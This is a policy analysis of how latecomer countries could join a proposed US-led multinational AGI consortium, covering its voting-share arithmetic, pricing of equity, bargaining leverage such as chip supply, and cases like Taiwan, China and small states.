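Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would have 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, countries in good standing 10 per cent and later buyers 23 per cent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the vote, including deploying a model, releasing its weights, choosing the company that develops AGI and amending the treaty.

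The founders together have 67 per cent, a third of a percentage point more than they need for major decisions, so the other shareholders, with 33 per cent, cannot block them. Latecomers therefore matter on these decisions only when the founders disagree. The eight smaller founders have an average of about 1.9 per cent each. If one of average size dissents, the remaining founders have 65.1 per cent and need about 1.5 points from other shareholders, which a single latecomer might supply.

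Under the draft treaty, latecomers could also help the United States to overrule its allies. The United States would need 14.7 points on top of its own 52, and the later buyers have 23. The main text of the proposal also requires two thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, to agree to any major decision, so latecomers' votes could replace those of at most three dissenting founders. The draft treaty omits this requirement. If the final treaty did too, the United States would have a good reason to court latecomers.

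The draft also doesn't settle which shares count towards the two thirds. Companies can buy equity but can't vote. The reserved 10 per cent may not carry votes either, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If only voting shares count, the percentages change:

| Shares without votes | Votes counted | United States | All founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
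| The reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| 23% bought by companies | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

In the last two cases, the United States could make major decisions alone under the draft treaty. If the reserved shares don't vote, companies would need to own only 12 per cent of the equity, not the full 23 per cent, for the United States to reach two thirds of the votes.

If the rule instead requires two thirds of all equity, including shares that can't vote, the founders in the last case would have 67 votes and need 66.7. Any ally with more than a third of a percentage point could then stop a major decision. The United States would therefore need nearly all of its allies to agree, whereas it would need none of them under the other counting rule.

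### Getting in, and at what price

Joining would be much easier than joining the WTO or the European Union. The draft invites every country, and the members would need a two-thirds vote to exclude one that offers the money and accepts the rules. A single member could not hold up an applicant the way Italy reportedly held up India's entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime. Even the United States could not exclude an applicant alone, unless the rule for counting votes gave it two thirds of them.

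Latecomers would buy their equity in stages. The draft does not fix the price or size of each stage, and neither is on its list of major decisions, so the United States could probably set both. It could sell the first shares cheaply and later ones at a high price, as founders may do to break up a bloc of outsiders. It could also sell most of the shares to companies. That would raise as much money as selling to governments and, if only voting shares count, would increase the American share of the vote.

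A country gets a seat on the board of governors only if it has provided more than 1 per cent of the investment, so at most 22 latecomers could have one. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 1 per cent of that is $10 billion. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects a cost of $6.6 billion in 2028, growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate the cost would be about $38 billion in 2030, and 1 per cent would be $380 million. Many middle-sized countries could afford $380 million but not $10 billion.

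Founders could also change the terms after a state had joined. Two thirds of the votes are enough to amend the treaty, decide whether an outsider is in good standing and enforce the project's agreements. A latecomer to the consortium would have no veto like the one Britain used to win its rebate from the European Community.

### Other designs for late entry

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that governments, funds and private individuals around the world buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI. A late investor would need a willing seller but not the consent of the other shareholders. It would pay more for the same stake if the company had grown in value. One per cent of a company costs $10 billion when the company is worth $1 trillion, and $100 billion when it is worth $10 trillion.

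These shares might bring income without much control. Bostrom, a philosopher, suggests classes of shares with different voting rights, such as one vote for an A share and 1,000 for a C share. If a company's founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all class C, and everyone else held A shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. The government of the country where the company is based could still restrict its exports. *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique* rates the AI industry's likely openness to Bostrom's model as medium or better, and to an Intelsat for AGI as low. Bostrom's model may therefore be easier to set up, though it would give a late government little protection against the host country.

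*Building CERN for AI*, a paper from the European think tank CFG, has more explicit rules of entry. It proposes a public laboratory founded by the EU with close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and could use the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and work only on less sensitive research and products. An existing member would guide each applicant through the process before the members voted on admission. Changing the expansion policy could require separate supermajorities of full members and founders.

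CFG also wants clear procedures for suspending or expelling members, including for "deliberate obstruction" of the laboratory's mission. This would deal with the problem the European Union had with Hungary. But a latecomer that held up a decision to get better terms might also be accused of obstruction, so the rule could discourage it from using its votes at all. The laboratory would not have a monopoly, however, so a dissatisfied member could buy AI elsewhere.

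The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is instead meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much better than people at every mental task. A council of the United States and China would run it and could add other states with significant power or "specific leverage" over AI development. A latecomer's influence would therefore depend openly on what it could withhold. The remaining countries would accept strict limits on training and get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions.

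### How a monopoly differs from a trade club

A state excluded by a true AGI monopoly would lose far more than a state outside the WTO does. Abecassis and colleagues warn that such a state might be unable to take part in whole sectors of the economy at any price. But under Forethought's draft, an outsider in good standing would keep some access, and the founders would decide how well off a state could be without joining.

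In the bargaining model, an applicant that would get 9 inside the club and 4 outside concedes 2. If the founders can credibly threaten to withdraw its good standing and reduce its outside value to 0, it concedes 4. The consortium's founders could make exclusion worse with one vote, whereas WTO members can do so only gradually, by lowering tariffs among themselves.

No developer has such a monopoly today. In December 2026 American companies have the strongest models, but the best open models, which are Chinese, are only months behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The American advantage in computing power is much larger. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had 4.7 times as much AI computing power as China in October 2025, and almost 14 times as much as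 the other G7 countries combined.

A lead of a few months could still become decisive if progress accelerates. If a measure of AI ability doubles every year, a country six months behind has 71 per cent of the leader's ability. If the measure doubles every month, the same delay leaves the country with less than 2 per cent. Until progress accelerates like this, a monopoly would depend on the training limits and on control of the chip supply, and other countries have some influence over both.

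Higher stakes make an offer harder to refuse, as they did for the Indian villagers in the ultimatum experiments, but they don't necessarily leave the newcomer worse off. Suppose that AGI raises the value of membership to 100, exclusion leaves the newcomer with 1, and the incumbents gain 1 from its entry. If the two sides split the total gain equally, the newcomer concedes 49 and keeps 51, far more than the 8 it had before the club existed. If the founders can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the newcomer may end up with barely more than 1.

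In its earlier report on Intelsat, Forethought argued that very large benefits make agreement easier, because even a small fraction of them is worth an enormous amount. The argument works less well for security than for income, because a country that becomes ten times richer may still be less safe if its rival becomes a thousand times richer.

Accession talks might also be too slow. WTO entrants have often negotiated for more than a decade, but Scher and colleagues think AI that can do AI research might produce greatly superhuman systems within months or a few years. If an applicant spent five years negotiating its terms, the founders might no longer need anything from it by the end. Buying equity under a standard contract would be much faster but would leave little room to negotiate.

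Leaving would also be harder than leaving a trade club. A country that leaves the WTO can raise its tariffs the next day, but a country that has stopped training advanced models can't restart where it left off. Its researchers may have moved abroad, and its chips will have aged while the project advanced. Joining therefore weakens a capable state's outside option in every later negotiation, so it should ask for more at the start than a trade bargain of the same value would justify.

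Members' incentive to comply weakens after they join the European Union, but it would not weaken after they joined the consortium, which could cut off their access to models and chips at any time. That threat would make a small member's promises more reliable, but it would not make the founders keep theirs.

### What a late joiner could withhold

Control of chip equipment is the strongest bargaining tool. The United States depends on ASML for chipmaking machines and on Taiwan's TSMC for chips, whereas in the 1960s it did not rely on any ally for satellite technology. Forethought suggests that supplier countries could threaten to stop supplying the United States, or to supply China instead. This threat is strongest before the project succeeds, because it weakens if the United States builds its own factories or already has enough chips to develop AGI.

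Energy gives a latecomer less leverage under the current draft. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so a late member with cheap electricity could not host any of it without an amendment. The founders might agree to one if they ran short of electricity.

Talented researchers are spread more widely than chips. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people who left home long ago and now work for American companies. A government could forbid its citizens to join the project, as Forethought suggests, but some would probably ignore the order or change citizenship. This leverage would also shrink as AI took over more of the research.

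Latecomers could make better use of these resources as a bloc. Forethought advises other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. European governments did this in the Intelsat talks, but the United States insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight. A leading power can weaken a bloc by choosing the other participants. Latecomers would have a harder time than those governments, because the founders could offer cheap equity to the first country that left the bloc.

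A rival project would help more if it could produce competitive AI. Abecassis and colleagues propose one for countries other than the two leaders. The founders would decide whether to license the models or release them openly, and countries could take part on terms ranging from founding membership to research partnership. Abecassis and colleagues believe such a group could reach the frontier by pooling its computers and researchers. But Leicht concludes in *The Moonshot* that middle powers have failed for years to get close to the frontier and are not set up to compete.

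Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their project would still need American-designed chips. The founders of an AGI consortium could therefore withhold them, especially if they controlled the chip supply for their own members. Even so, a rival project that was only fairly likely to succeed could improve a latecomer's terms. The founders might offer concessions to prevent it from starting, though they would lose that reason once they had a monopoly.

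China's World AI Cooperation Organization would help less because it does not build AGI. But *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts the organization's open membership with Western groups that select members for their commitment to democracy and human rights, so the organization could at least help a wide range of states coordinate their demands.

Some states could threaten the project. Forethought mentions cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and war as ways for countries to discourage the United States from developing AGI alone. Only a few countries could make such threats credibly, and an outsider that actually attacked would lose its good standing. The founders might still make concessions to a strong rival in return for its cooperation. If the rival's abstention from the race were worth 9 to the founders, and membership were worth 9 to the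 rival and its outside option 6, an equal split of the gains would set the rival's concession at −3, meaning that the founders would concede 3 to the rival.

### Would the founders keep a promise to renegotiate?

Forethought calls its treaty an interim arrangement. The members must agree on permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. A latecomer might accept a small share of the votes for a few years because of this promise, as Intelsat's latecomers did. But the draft contains no rule for what happens if the talks fail and no specific guarantees for latecomers.

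In 1964 the United States was giving up influence that it expected to lose anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance in AI grows.

Suppose the leading country's payoff is 8 under the interim terms, 6 under fairer ones, and 5 if its partners leave. If they can credibly threaten to leave, it accepts the fairer terms. If AGI then raises its payoff alone to 9, the threat no longer works, because the country would do better without them. A promise to renegotiate is credible only if the partners will still be able to hurt the leader when the renegotiation is due.

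It is unclear which way the advantage will move. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far less computing power, which suggests that a lead is hard to keep. But the cost of competing is growing quickly, and AI that speeds up AI research could help the leader most. Waiting until five years after AGI is also risky for suppliers, because by then the project may have all the chips it needs or be able to design substitutes for what it used to buy.

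Latecomers could ask for an earlier date for new talks. CFG's design includes a plan to change the laboratory's governance when AI reaches agreed levels of ability, and a similar clause could start the talks while suppliers still had leverage. The treaty could also reduce the American vote automatically if the members missed the deadline. Extending the kill switches to some latecomers would help more, since a country with a working switch would not have to rely on the leader's goodwill. None of these measures would reliably restrain a country that had already gained a decisive military advantage.

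### A state that supplies chips

Taiwan, the obvious candidate for late membership, would probably join if the founders made a reasonable offer before they had AGI. It depends heavily on the United States for its security and would have much to lose as an outsider. The founders would also need Taiwan, because they can't deny advanced chips to outsiders without the main manufacturer's cooperation. Forethought suggests that Taiwan might get its equity at a reduced price in exchange for chip factories.

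Taiwan would probably keep its promises. It has little prospect of building AGI alone, and breaking with the project would endanger both its chip sales and its protection. The greater risk is that the founders would lose interest in keeping theirs after building chip factories elsewhere.

Taiwan's influence would be considerable at first but would come mostly from its factories. With 5 per cent of the votes, it could make up for two average-sized founders that dissented on a major decision, but not three. It should therefore use its early leverage to get lasting rights, such as a share in the kill switches, rather than a larger discount on its equity.

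### A large rival

China would probably refuse to join on these terms while it remained a few months behind. It would have to give up its independent programme for a minority stake in a US-controlled project. Even if it bought the entire 23 per cent, it would need the support of about six of the eight smaller founders to block a major decision. As an outsider in good standing, it would get less than 1 per cent of the profits.

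A much larger American lead would make China more willing to join but give the founders less reason to offer good terms. Fear of losing control of AI could change both sides' calculations and make China more likely to accept something like Scher and colleagues' treaty, which gives it equal standing with the United States from the start. Forethought does not propose China as a founding member because it assumes the United States would refuse.

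China's lasting compliance would be doubtful without intrusive inspections. China has the researchers and computers to run a secret project, and the reward for success could be enormous. Threatening to cut off its access would help only if inspectors could detect cheating early enough. China would also have good reason to fear that the United States was cheating, so inspectors would have to check both countries.

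China would have more influence than any other latecomer because it could resume competing. If it dismantled its own programme to satisfy the inspectors, it would gradually lose that ability and be left with only its votes. It therefore has a strong reason to insist on a veto before joining.

### A small state with little to offer

A small state would almost certainly accept the conditions for good standing. It wouldn't train a model with 10^27 FLOP anyway, so the limit would hardly affect it, and its share of the reserve could be worth a great deal per person. Full membership is less attractive. It adds the right to buy frontier chips and a return on any investment, but a state that can't afford 1 per cent of the project would have no seat on the board. Many small states would probably do better to remain outsiders in good standing.

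Such a state would probably comply for as long as its access lasted, because cheating would bring it little and losing AI-related trade could ruin it. This dependence would also make it hard for the state to refuse new demands, even ones unrelated to AI, such as how to vote at the United Nations.

A small state that joined late would have almost no influence alone. Even if the reserved shares carried votes, all the non-founders in the world voting together would fall just short of blocking the founders. Small states would have more influence if they could share a board seat, as Intelsat's permanent agreement allowed, but Forethought's draft has no such rule.
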